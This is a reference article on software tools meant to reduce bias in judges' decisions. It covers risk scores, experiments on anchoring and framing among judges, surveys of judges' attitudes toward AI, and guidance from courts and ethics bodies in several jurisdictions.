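# Advisory and decisional use of algorithms in tools meant to reduce judicial bias

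## What is a bias-reduction tool for judges, and when does it advise or decide?

A bias-reduction tool for judges is software that developers or court administrations offer to judges at least partly to make their decisions less affected by prejudice, cognitive error or arbitrary inconsistency. The simplest tools show judges statistics about their own past rulings. Others estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, suggest what to decide, or draft the ruling. A fully automatic system would issue the decision without a judge. The best-known examples are the risk scores that US courts use in decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole.

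The use of a tool is advisory when its output informs a judge who reaches the decision by his or her own reasoning. It is decisional when the output settles the outcome, either formally or because the judge adopts it without independent judgment. A judge still makes the final decision in nearly all uses of these tools, but that does not make them all advisory. Adoption without independent judgment causes most of the difficulty, because it depends on how the judge thinks and works, which nobody can determine by examining the software.

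### What "bias" covers

Group disparity means that litigants of different race, ethnicity or gender get different outcomes in otherwise similar cases. *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (2017) draws its evidence that judges contribute to this disparity from their scores on the Implicit Association Test (a timed sorting task that measures how readily a person links a group with good or bad qualities), from experiments, and from archives of case outcomes. Engel's survey of the experiments, *Judicial Decision-Making* (2022), adds that such bias can affect decisions even when people want to be impartial. Race, ethnicity and gender all bias decisions, and so does a tattoo, which people take as a sign of guilt.

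In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, Peluso Lopes (2025) distinguishes social bias, which rests on stereotypes, from cognitive error, which is faulty reasoning that can occur whoever the parties are. Anchoring is the cognitive error that matters most for software, because so many tools show the judge a number, and a number or answer seen first pulls later judgments toward it.

The outcome of a case depends on who hears it, because some judges are more severe than others and even detailed sentencing guidelines leave them room to differ. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) suspect that judges also have no stable number in mind for a given offender. Psychological research suggests that people construct such numbers afresh each time from whatever the context supplies, whereas courts proceed as though each offender had a correct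 sentence, which judges measure with some error. In experiments with over 600 trial judges in three countries, judges gave shorter sentences when they worked in months rather than years, and the order in which they sentenced two defendants changed the sentences. If this account is right, judges without any prejudice would still give erratic sentences.

A tool can reduce one of these faults while making another more widespread. If every judge in a courthouse followed the same score, inconsistency between them would largely disappear, but any group disparity in the score would affect every defendant.

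### The magistrate-judge experiment

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich ran the best-known test of cognitive error among judges, reported in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). They gave a brief questionnaire to 167 US federal magistrate judges at an educational conference (*Judging by Heuristic*, 2002). Magistrate judges handle pretrial matters, settlement talks and some trials in the federal trial courts.

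*Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes the anchoring test, in which judges set compensation for a freelance electrician hit by a delivery company's truck after its brakes failed. He had spent months in hospital and could no longer use his legs. The researchers randomly assigned the judges to two groups. One group of 66 read only these facts, while the other 50 also read that the company wanted the case dismissed because it fell short of $75,000, the minimum for a federal lawsuit of this type. The request was hopeless given the injuries, and all but two of the judges who ruled on it turned it down. Yet the group that saw the figure awarded $882,000 on average, nearly 30% less than the $1,249,000 awarded by the group that didn't. The highest awards fell most, with the top quarter starting at $1,000,000 instead of $1,925,000.

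The framing test described in *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) measured whether judges treat a gain and an equivalent loss alike. Judges advised one party to a $200,000 copyright dispute on whether to settle. The plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $50,000 in legal fees. Half of the judges advised a plaintiff who had been offered $60,000, and the other half advised a defendant facing a demand for $140,000. A trial was worth 0.5 × $200,000 − $50,000 = $50,000 to the plaintiff on average, and would cost the defendant 0.5 × $200,000 + $50,000 = $150,000, so settling was $10,000 better for either side. Judges still favoured settlement more for the plaintiff, who was choosing between gains, than for the defendant, who was choosing between losses.

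The questionnaire also covered hindsight bias (seeing a past event as more predictable than it was), the inverse fallacy (confusing the probability of the evidence given a fact with the probability of the fact given the evidence) and egocentric bias (overrating one's own abilities). All five illusions had a significant effect on the judges. They did somewhat better than other people on framing and the inverse fallacy, and no better on the other three.

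These were short hypothetical cases without lawyers' arguments, and Rachlinski and colleagues concede that judges might have inferred from the $75,000 that the company thought the claim was worth little. A German experiment avoided that objection by having judges roll dice before sentencing an imaginary robber. The roll influenced the sentence, although such an odd task may have made it hard for the judges to take the case seriously. Anchoring of judges is well established, but the size of the effect in real courtrooms is less certain. The evidence on framing is more mixed. *Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) cites a recent experiment in which judges seemed less prone to framing effects than law students and laypeople.

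Some commentators argue from such findings that if human judges are biased and their reasoning is hidden anyway, courts might as well hand the work to software that is at least consistent. Peluso Lopes rejects this, arguing that the software has its own errors and biases, which are hard to detect and which it can repeat on a scale that no single judge could.

### How a risk score works and how bias gets into it

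A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or to face a new arrest. To build one, statisticians collect records of past defendants: facts known at the time of the decision, such as age, current charge and criminal history, and what happened afterwards. They then choose weights for those facts so that the weighted sum predicts the outcome as closely as possible. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools, find that most of the instruments in use rely on older statistics of this sort, and that modern machine learning is rare. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American pretrial tool, uses nine factors, and its weights appear to come from logistic regression, which has this form:

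log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₉x₉

Here p is the probability of the bad outcome, each x is a fact about the defendant, and each b is the weight of that fact. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio, the number by which the fact multiplies the odds. The designers rounded these ratios to whole numbers to make scoring easier, so a fact that roughly doubles the odds would add two points.

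Somebody must then decide where "high risk" begins. A lower threshold identifies more of the people who would cause trouble, but it also labels more people who would not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a normative choice, which data cannot settle. The predictions are also not very accurate. For six pretrial instruments, the review reports values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one defendant who later failed and one who did not, such a tool ranks the one who failed as riskier about two times in three.

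Bias can enter through the records, which show arrests, and an arrest depends on the conduct of the police as well as the defendant. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents collect more arrests for the same behaviour. Those arrests raise their scores, and further arrests then seem to confirm the scores. Leaving race out of the formula does not prevent this, because age and postcode correlate with it; in American criminal data, Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out gender can also do harm, since a tool that treats women like men may overstate women's risk.

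The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score, was about what counts as fair. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants had been labelled higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The vendor replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with about the same rate of rearrest in both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that 60% of people labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk are rearrested, whatever their group. If half of one group and a fifth of another are labelled high risk, the label falls on a third of the people who are not rearrested in the first group and a ninth in the second. When rearrest rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can be calibrated in this sense and also give both groups the same rates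 of mistaken high-risk and mistaken low-risk labels. A court that adopts such a score therefore has to choose which kind of unfairness matters more.

### From four stages to six levels

Risk scores occupy the middle of the range of tools. The others are easier to place if a decision is broken into parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an option, and acting on the choice. They also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Barysė and Sarel apply the stages to courts, where a judge finds the relevant case law, draws inferences from it, ranks the possible outcomes and writes up the verdict. Software can do any of these in part or in full. The 296 people they surveyed thought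 a moderate degree of automation was fairest for gathering information, and preferred less at the later stages.

Six levels of automation follow from the stages. A report on past rulings (level 1) mostly gathers information. A flag or question during a case (level 2) and a score (level 3) provide analysis. A recommendation (level 4) goes beyond prediction and explicitly suggests what to decide, so it reaches the stage of choosing. A draft ruling (level 5) begins the stage of acting, and an automatic decision (level 6) completes it. This single list is this reference's own simplification of the original scheme, in which a court could fully automate its legal research and still leave the choice of outcome entirely to the judge.

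In a hypothetical bail hearing, a judge must decide whether to release a 23-year-old defendant before trial, and on what terms. He is charged with burglary, has a job, and missed one court date two years ago.

| Level | What the judge sees | What she still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report on past rulings | Before the hearing, a table showing that she required cash bail in 60% of last year's burglary cases, against 40% for her colleagues | Everything about this defendant, who does not appear in the report |
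| 2. Flag or question | After she enters $10,000, a notice that this equals the prosecutor's request and is twice her usual figure for the charge | Whether she has good reasons for the figure, and what to order if she has none |
| 3. Score | A 4 out of 6 for missing court, with a note that 30% of past defendants with this score did so | Whether 30% is too much, what might lower it, and how much his job counts |
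| 4. Recommendation | "Release, with reminders by text message and monthly reporting" | Whether to accept the suggestion |
| 5. Draft ruling | A finished release order with findings and reasons, ready for signature | Whether to sign, change or discard it |
| 6. Automatic decision | Nothing until the order has taken effect | Nothing, unless somebody asks for a review |

The notice at level 2 is a pattern flag, which marks a ruling, or a series of rulings, that departs from a comparison group or tracks a factor that should not matter. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, proposes tools for the first two levels. One would look for patterns in her earlier decisions, such as skewing too often in one direction. Another would record her first leaning in a case and show it to her again later, so that she could ask whether her analysis had tested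 that instinct or merely followed it. She wants such prompts to be questions, so that the judge stays in control.

A judge given only a probability, at level 3, has to decide for herself how much risk is too much, whereas a level 4 recommendation already includes someone else's answer. A score shown only as "high risk" includes part of that answer too, so it is closer to level 4 than the word "score" suggests.

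### Why a right to override is not enough

An override is a judge's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Two opposite tendencies affect how often judges override the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment.

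A tool may do more than advise even when the judge can override it. Suppose two judges each receive 100 bail recommendations and follow 95 of them. One reads the file and forms a view before looking at the recommendation. The other glances at the recommendation and signs. Only the first judge made her own decisions, although both had the same right to override the tool and used it equally often. Older figures on human advice are similarly ambiguous. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study in which judges and probation officers agreed on the sentence in over 80% of cases, which could reflect deference or a shared view of the facts. Deference is easier to detect when the advice is wrong. When officials in Maryland filled in sentencing forms incorrectly, the faulty recommendations influenced judges' sentences, although the judges were free to depart from them.

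A number may influence judges even after they reject it. The magistrate judges who denied the motion to dismiss still awarded the electrician less. In a later experiment that Guthrie reports, judges who learned of a $10 million settlement demand, which the rules of evidence barred them from considering, awarded $2,210,000 on average, compared with $808,000 among judges who saw no figure. In the same way, a judge who overrides a tool's recommended bail of $10,000 and sets $7,000 might have set $2,000 if she had not seen the recommendation.

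Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override risk tools, and that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges therefore do not generally obey the tools blindly, but frequent overrides do not prove that their independent reasoning is sound. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish facts about the case that the software has no data on from noise such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's demeanour, and an override can rest on either. The line between the two is open to dispute. They list a gang tattoo among the facts a judge might usefully notice, while Engel counts the inference from tattoos to guilt as a stereotype.

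Whether a use is advisory therefore depends on how the judge reached the outcome. It matters whether she had other information and the time to weigh it, and whether she could defend the result without citing the tool. A tool can influence decisions and still be advisory, since advice that never changed a decision would be pointless. A level 3 score becomes decisional when a judge detains everyone who scores above a 4, and a level 5 draft can stay advisory if the judge had settled on the outcome before opening it. Courts and legislatures cannot directly observe how a judge reached an outcome, so their legal tests have to rely on outward signs.

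## What do judges say they would accept?

Researchers have asked judges in the United States, the United Kingdom and Portugal about AI in their own work. Judges are most willing to let software find and organise material, and least willing to let it decide serious cases. Their views on scores and recommendations, which the best-known bias-reduction tools produce, are harder to establish because many of the answers concern AI in general. A judge who uses a chatbot to check her grammar may still object to risk scores.

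### The National Judicial College question

In January 2020 the National Judicial College, which trains judges in Reno, Nevada, asked everyone on its mailing list, yes or no, whether AI "holds promise to remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions". Of the 381 judges who answered, 243 (64%) said no. Fine, Le and Miller (2023), in *Content Analysis of Judges' Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools*, studied the comments that 168 of the judges added.

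They split the comments into 325 statements of one idea each and sorted these into themes taken mostly from earlier research. A statement could fall under several themes. Overall, 229 statements were negative about AI, 63 were positive and 33 were neutral.

| Theme | Statements | What the judges meant |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors | 84 | Only a person can grasp some of what matters, such as the effect on a victim |
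| Data integrity | 73 | Biased records and human programmers pass their bias on to the software |
| Judicial discretion | 61 | The decision belongs to an independent judge |
| Usefulness | 48 | Data and patterns would help |
| Individual cases | 39 | Every defendant has a story that a formula leaves out |
| Replacement | 30 | Computers might take over from judges |
| Making bias worse | 26 | Software would add new biases or deepen old ones |
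| Need for guidelines | 19 | Somebody should test and inspect the tools first |
| Help against one's own bias | 18 | Judges have implicit biases, and AI might remove some of their effect |

These are counts of statements, so the 84 on human factors may come from far fewer than 84 judges. Only 18 statements were about the judge's own bias, although the question was about bias.

Fine and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion, but the College gave the judges no accuracy figures. Many of the judges' comments were also specific criticisms. One wrote that non-white defendants have longer criminal histories because they have more contact with the police. Statisticians recognise the same problem with arrest records. Another judge feared that a biased program with a reputation for being unbiased would be almost impossible to challenge. Some of the 64% may have been averse to algorithms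 whatever the evidence, but a yes-or-no answer cannot distinguish them from judges with reasoned doubts.

A judge who answers "no" might still be willing to use the tools. The judge could expect a risk score to reduce bias without removing it, or think it useless against bias but helpful for spotting defendants likely to miss court. Fine and colleagues found that judges in both groups wanted the tools to supplement judges, not replace them. These judges supported advisory use in principle, although Fine and colleagues do not count how many expressed this view.

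The judges chose whether to answer, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to do so. A single question covered both bail and sentencing, so it is often unclear which one a judge had in mind. The College did not ask about age, experience or familiarity with AI. The answers also date from January 2020, before courts moved hearings online in the pandemic and before modern language models reached the public. They are best read as views on risk scores (level 3), though the judges who worried about replacement were evidently thinking of level 6.

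### What UK judges would delegate

*Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on three one-hour focus groups with 12 UK judges. Five sat in the Supreme Court, one in the Court of Appeal, five in the High Court and one in the County Court, which hears ordinary civil claims.

The judges were happy to hand over routine administration to AI. One suggested extensions of time, where a court can reverse a mistake. They also saw uses for AI in legal research, in summarising piles of documents too large for anybody to read, and in rewriting judgments for the public or for a child affected by the case. However, they did not yet trust it for legal work. Several had tested chatbots on cases they knew well and got plausible but wrong answers. In one test, the chatbot invented citations and, although it found the right case, summarised it as holding the opposite of what the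 court had decided.

Judges say they would not delegate fact-finding in the trial courts. A trial judge often has to decide which witness is telling the truth, and a judge who mostly hears such cases described this as the main part of the job. Software that sets out "the facts" has to use one account before the judge has chosen between them. On appeal the facts are usually settled already, and one participant called setting them out again extremely tedious. Another wanted AI to write the three-quarters of a judgment that covers the facts, the law and the parties' arguments, leaving the judge to add the decision. Such a draft would leave the disputed question to the judge in an appeal, but it could decide the case in a trial, where so much depends on whose account goes into it.

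The level of the court also affected views on drafting. Supreme Court judges said they write their own judgments and go back to the original documents even when a human assistant has prepared a summary. The groups thought AI drafts would be more useful in courts with many cases and little time to write.

The stakes mattered as much as the type of court. One judge could accept a cheap AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but struggled to see any role for AI in deciding whether to send somebody to prison or take children into care. The groups discussed letting AI resolve some small claims entirely, which would be level 6. One participant thought society might insist, as a matter of principle, that a human decide whether to remove children from their families, even if AI did it better. Others argued that people accept losing more easily when a person has listened to them, a claim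 that evidence could overturn. The judges recognised that attitudes might change after years of AI deciding other things.

On sentencing, the UK judges sounded more open than the Americans had in 2020. They thought AI could analyse the offender's background and earlier cases and recommend a sentence, which is level 4. One participant said sentencing guidelines exist to reduce subjectivity and variation. Another thought that, for most minor offences, involving a human made sentencing worse because it let in each judge's preferences. The two groups were answering different questions, though, because the Americans had to say whether AI could remove bias, while the UK judges were discussing where it might help.

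The UK judges also disagreed about bias. One thought AI could counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. A judge searching through documents usually has an answer in mind, which the software hasn't been given. But she can lose this advantage by revealing her answer in how she words the request. Others asked whether the databases are discriminatory. One was most excited about searching court data for inequalities in how the justice system works, which resembles a level 1 report on a whole court system instead of on one judge.

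One judge was certain that AI could save 10% of his or her time by providing "a short summary and suggestion of what the right answer is". The judge meant this as a way to get through paperwork, but a suggested answer is a level 4 recommendation, and a judge who sees it before forming a view is at risk of anchoring on it.

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen's *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter on the same discussions, adds two comments that the researchers had not reported at first. One judge said that writing a judgment is part of thinking the result through, and that software that works by prediction does not reason this way. The chapter connects this to an old dispute in legal philosophy. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a US Supreme Court justice, defined law as a prediction of what courts will do. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that law must also guide people who want to know what it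 requires of them. A judge is in that position, since predicting what judges usually do does not tell her what she should do.

In the other comment, a participant warned that fewer lawyers would join the High Court if AI made the work less enjoyable, since new judges usually take a large pay cut. This is a legitimate concern for a court system, but it has no bearing on whether a tool makes decisions fairer.

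The study had 12 participants, 11 from the higher courts and one from the County Court, so it is much more useful for understanding judges' reasons than for measuring how common those reasons are. Most of the enthusiasm for automating high-volume work may also have come from participants who do little of it. One judge proposed giving AI assistance to a random half of judges and comparing how often each group's decisions go to appeal. Another replied that it would take 500 years to collect enough data. Appeals would also be a poor measure of bias, because a higher court sees one case at a time and can easily miss a pattern across hundreds.

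### Use is not approval

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of 1,738 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of them.

Most of this use was for tasks other than deciding cases. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about tasks, 30% used AI for legal research and 15.5% to review documents. Five judges (4.5%) used it to "inform decisions", two to draft documents filed in cases and two to "make decisions", though nobody knows what those last two meant by it. Jaitley and colleagues also report that 12 judges (10.9%) used AI for a broader category, "decision making", but this includes preparing questions for a hearing, and at least five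 of the 12 did only that task within the category.

Even judges' reports of AI use are not always reliable. Fifteen judges who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" had just reported using one of the listed tools, including three who reported weekly use. Judges may also not know what happens in their own chambers, as several admitted. One described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version, which cited 11 cases, ten of them fake.

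This survey's closest measure of approval is the judges' policies on AI use by their staff. A third of the judges permitted it, including 7.4% who encouraged it. Another 20.4% prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. When Jaitley and colleagues asked about the future of AI in the judiciary, almost equal numbers of judges were optimistic and worried. These answers don't directly show whether judges would accept a particular tool. A judge who lets her clerks use AI for research might reject any suggestion it made about bail, but the survey would count her the same way as a colleague who would welcome both.

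The 12 listed tools were general chatbots and legal research products, and none provided risk scores or reports on past rulings. A judge who consulted a risk score at every bail hearing could therefore have truthfully answered "never" to every item. The survey is good evidence of the extent of AI use in federal chambers but weak evidence on bias-reduction tools.

In Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), Linna, who co-led the research, argues that a random sample is a good basis for extrapolating to all federal judges. It is better than an open invitation to a mailing list, but nearly four in five of the selected judges did not reply, and interest in AI may have influenced who did. Even if the 112 who replied were typical, the 38.4% figure would be uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction. Only six appeals judges replied,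 too few to support any conclusion about them.

Studies of enthusiasts need even more careful interpretation. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a report by the National Center for State Courts, an American organisation that supports court administration. Every participating judge used generative AI (software that produces text on request), which is unsurprising because they had been identified as early adopters. The limited way they used it is more informative. They found AI most helpful for administrative work such as planning training events and drafting speeches. Some used it to summarise long filings or draft written work, and they insisted that it should only speed up certain tasks.

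In 13 interviews from late 2025, some judges said they drafted with AI only after deciding the case. Deciding first can keep a level 5 draft advisory, but it would not satisfy the UK judge who regarded writing as part of reaching the result. A judge who writes her own reasons sometimes finds that they do not hold up, and a fluent AI draft can keep her from noticing. It is also hard for anyone else to verify that a judge decided before drafting.

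### The one survey that offered levels

Among these studies, only the Portuguese survey asked judges to choose directly between levels of automation. Martinho (2024), in *Surveying Judges about artificial intelligence*, analysed 279 judges' answers from March and April 2023. She adapted the four-stage questions that Barysė and Sarel had asked the public, and asked the judges which level of automation would lead to the fairest outcome at each stage. For the last stage, writing the decision, the judges chose from five options that roughly match the six levels used here.

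| Option for writing the decision | Nearest level |
|---|---|
| Only the judge writes it | No automation |
| Software writes a text, which the judge can accept, edit or reject | 5 |
| Software writes a text and the judge has limited time to reject it; in more complex cases she writes it herself | Between 5 and 6 |
| Software writes a text, which the judge sees but can edit only in exceptional cases | Close to 6 |
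| Software writes the decision and sends it to the parties; the judge reviews it only if one of them appeals | 6 |

The two options between levels 5 and 6 keep a judge formally in the process, but a busy judge could let the software decide by doing nothing. Few of the Portuguese judges wanted anything like this. 21% of them liked the idea of high or full automation for gathering information, and only about 3% liked it for the later stages. They preferred little automation for writing the decision.

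In the two middle stages, the judges were more open to automation in selection than in analysis. Martinho defines selection as choosing the best decision for the case, so the result, read literally, means they would rather have help with the outcome than with the arguments. This is puzzling, because she also concludes from their comments that they consider deciding a case inherently human. The judges may have pictured software that lists options for them to choose from, or they may have taken the stage's name, "information selection", to mean picking out relevant material. Until somebody repeats the question with a concrete example, the survey is weak evidence that judges would accept recommendations.

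The comments support the limit that UK judges set on AI in fact-finding. Martinho invited each judge to comment on how AI would affect one legal principle. On the judge's freedom to assess evidence, ten comments were negative, two were positive, and the rest were neutral. On equality, seven were positive and four negative. Some judges expected AI to make the outcomes of similar cases more consistent, but others saw this uniformity as a danger. One predicted that judges would tend to follow the system's proposals and repeat the majority solution, to the detriment of cases that do not fit the statistics. In a separate question, 175 of the 279 judges both expected and worried that AI would lead to rules being applied mechanically, with little regard for circumstances.

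Senior judges were clearly overrepresented in Martinho's survey, with 54% of Portugal's Supreme Court judges taking part, compared with 12% of judges in the lower courts, where most fact-finding happens. Martinho regards the sample as balanced because the judges' scores for openness to technology formed roughly a bell curve, but that cannot show that the judges who didn't respond held similar views to those who did.

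The survey also leaves out the mildest tools, which are reports on past rulings (level 1) and pattern flags (level 2). Its four stages all concern software that works on the case, while these tools examine the judge. Some judges might find them easier to accept because they leave the case entirely to the judge, and others might resent them as surveillance, but none of these studies included a question about this.

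## Where do courts, judicial ethics bodies and bar groups draw the line?

Michigan and West Virginia issued the first advisory opinions on the ethics of judges' use of AI in 2023, according to Gray (2024) in an article for the National Center for State Courts. Courts in several countries have since published their own advice. Nearly all of them say that the judge decides, but a judge can delegate much of the work and still be the person who decides. The tests also differ, so a bias-reduction tool may pass only some of them. West Virginia looks at the outcome of the case, Quebec at the task, New York at what the judge has delegated, and several other bodies mainly at who takes responsibility.

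Most of the guidance from these bodies concerns generative AI such as chatbots. This includes Quebec's guidelines, Pennsylvania's ethics guidance and the *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative pour les tribunaux* (2025) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. Risk scores and reports on past rulings usually use ordinary statistics, so much of the advice does not strictly apply to them, though the reasons behind it often do.

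### The outcome: West Virginia

In opinion 2023-22, listed in the index of its *Advisory Opinions*, the West Virginia Judicial Investigation Commission said that judges may use AI for research but should "NEVER use AI to reach a conclusion on the outcome of a case". Its reason was "perceived bias that may be built into the program", a phrase Gray also quotes.

Evidence could undermine that reason. If tests showed that a bail tool treated Black and white defendants more evenly than the judges who used it, concern about bias would be a reason to favour the tool, but the Commission's "never" would still rule it out.

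West Virginia's rule clearly excludes automatic decisions (level 6), and probably recommendations (level 4) as well. Risk scores are harder to place. A score of 4 out of 6 for the risk of missing court is a prediction, and the judge still has to conclude whether to detain the defendant, but she uses the score in reaching that conclusion. On a strict reading, judges could not consult a risk score at a bail hearing, while on a looser one they could, as long as the score did not determine their decision.

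The Commission called the drafting of opinions and orders "a gray area" that needs "extreme caution". It compared the program to a law clerk, whom a judge cannot blame for a bad ruling. The judge should decide which way to rule, tell the program, and then check that the draft matches her decision. Deciding first protects the outcome from anchoring but protects the reasons less. The program will produce an argument for detention or release just as readily, depending on which it is told to justify, so a persuasive draft is not evidence that the decision was right.

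The judicial ethics opinion published by the State Bar of Michigan mainly requires judges to keep up with technology, including AI, and does not list forbidden uses. According to a passage Gray quotes, judges should consider whether an algorithm weighs factors that the law or society deems inappropriate, or gives a factor the wrong weight. A risk score might, for example, count a defendant's youth against them when a judge would treat it as a reason for leniency. Michigan also wants courts to put on the record how they reached their conclusions. This approach suits risk scores better than a ban on AI-made outcomes does, because it directs judges to the choices built into the score, but it assumes that they can find out what those choices are.

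### The task: Quebec

In March 2026, La Presse reported that a Quebec ruling cited nonexistent cases, raising the possibility that a judge had used generative AI. The episode added urgency to work the courts had already begun, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). The chief judges of the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Quebec and the municipal courts signed common guidelines on 31 August. The courts' announcement, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026), describes the guidelines as recommendations.

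The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* reserve legal reasoning, the analysis of facts, the assessment of evidence and credibility, the outcome, and the reasons for the decision for the judge. Under the guidelines, a judge may consider using AI to correct or translate her own texts (except draft judgments), do administrative work, find information in a document she supplies, prepare a chronology of facts she has already identified, and write a strictly descriptive summary of testimony.

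The courts distinguish descriptive from normative selection. Software may assist with descriptive selection, which means reporting what a witness said and in what order. Only the judge may do normative selection, which means deciding which parts are relevant, decisive or credible. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a summary, because anyone who reduces three hours of testimony to a page has to judge what matters in order to choose what to leave out.

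To catch errors, the courts require the judge to check the summary against her notes, the recording or the transcript. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that such checks are weak against omissions. A reader can look up an invented citation, but nothing on the page reveals a missing fact or authority, so the reader can find it only by redoing the work. A judge may notice an omission if she remembers the testimony well, but probably not if she wanted the summary because she could not remember it.

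Under the guidelines, judges must not use AI if doing so has the "effect or purpose" of determining the outcome, assessing credibility, interpreting disputed facts or their relevance, or formulating reasons. The word "effect" makes this test much stricter than one based on intention. A judge may ask for a neutral summary and discover only afterwards that it has changed her view of a witness.

The guidelines end with a non-binding checklist, which covers whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its text as a starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier thinking. A dated note of her first view would be one of the few outward signs that her use of the tool was advisory.

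Quebec's objection to AI judging is also more fundamental than West Virginia's. The chief judges call judging an exclusively human act that rests on deliberation, context, dignity and moral responsibility. This objection would stand even if a tool were proven less biased than judges. The chief judges see potential in specialised tools built and authorised for courts, and say they are cautious partly because no such tool exists today. They might allow an authorised tool to assist judges more, but the judge would still make the decision.

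### Drafting without judgment: New York

The New York courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence set out an interim policy and a set of ethical considerations in its *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). The policy has bound the state's judges and court staff since October 2025 and requires them to ensure that AI tools are "never actually engaged in the decision-making tasks" that judges have an ethical duty to perform. The ethical considerations come from one of the committee's subcommittees, which says they are not formal guidelines. They allow judges to use approved tools to help draft or edit opinions, but AI must not "obscure or usurp" the judges' authorship or legal analysis. Williams summarises the position as permission to delegate drafting but not judgment.

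The two documents are hard to reconcile. The interim policy lists approved generative AI products, which in its first version included Microsoft's Copilot Chat and the free version of ChatGPT, but it also describes general-purpose AI programs as unsuitable for legal writing and research. Approval means only that a product is technically safe to use. Together, the documents allow a judge to draft an opinion with an approved tool but describe the best-known approved tools as unsuitable for that work.

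Readers also can't tell from a finished ruling whether the judge delegated any of it. The line between deciding and writing assumes that judges decide first, which one of the UK judges in the focus groups denied.

The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board takes almost the same position in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It tells judges that AI may be useful for preliminary research or drafting but "cannot substitute for a Judicial Officer's discernment", particularly about who is telling the truth. The board also warns that algorithmic recommendations may look authoritative even when they are opaque or unreliable. Its guidance has some practical force because disciplinary authorities may consider a judge's compliance. The board also recommends that chambers track their AI use, although Pennsylvania does not yet require disclosure.

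### Responsibility for the result

Other bodies put less weight on what a judge delegates and more on who is responsible for the result. Five American judges and a professor who belonged to a working group of an American Bar Association task force wrote the guidelines for judges in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines represent their own views, not the association's policy. Under them, judges "remain solely responsible for their decisions" and must verify anything that goes out in their name.

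Dixon and colleagues are unusual in mentioning the kind of tool that most research on bias has studied. They say that judges should exercise "great caution" when using AI as an aid in deciding pretrial release, the consequences of a conviction or other significant matters, and that how the developer trained the tool and tested it for validity, reliability and bias is critically important. They set no standard that a tool must meet, so a judge could exercise great caution about a poorly tested score and still use it.

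In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) commits the judiciary to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. In the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, stressed that judges are personally responsible for all material produced in their name. Because "support" could describe anything from correcting spelling to recommending an offender's sentence, the testing and safeguards will matter more in practice than the word.

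The Supreme Court of the Philippines set a loose limit on the use of AI in decisions but strict controls on the tools themselves. Its February 2026 framework, as described in Advocates Philippines' *SC Approves Human-Centered AI Rules; Affirms Human Judgment In Courts*, does not allow any AI output to be the "sole basis" for a decision. A judge could comply by adding one reason of her own to a recommendation she had already decided to follow. The full court must authorise each tool, and pilot tests must come before wider use. Users must disclose the tool, its version, its purpose and the level of human oversight. Outsiders can check whether a court has met these tool requirements, though they can rarely verify that a judge has thought independently.

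The differences between these approaches are clearest in everyday work.

| Task | Quebec courts | New York committee | Dixon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading a draft judgment | No | Yes, with an approved tool | Yes |
| Drafting the reasons | No | Help with drafting, while the analysis stays with the judge | Only routine administrative orders appear on their list |
| Researching the law | Only searches within documents the judge supplies | Yes, alongside traditional research | Yes, if the tool's training covered reputable legal authorities |
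| Summarising evidence | Description only, with no interpretation | Long documents, within confidentiality limits | Yes, including depositions and exhibits |

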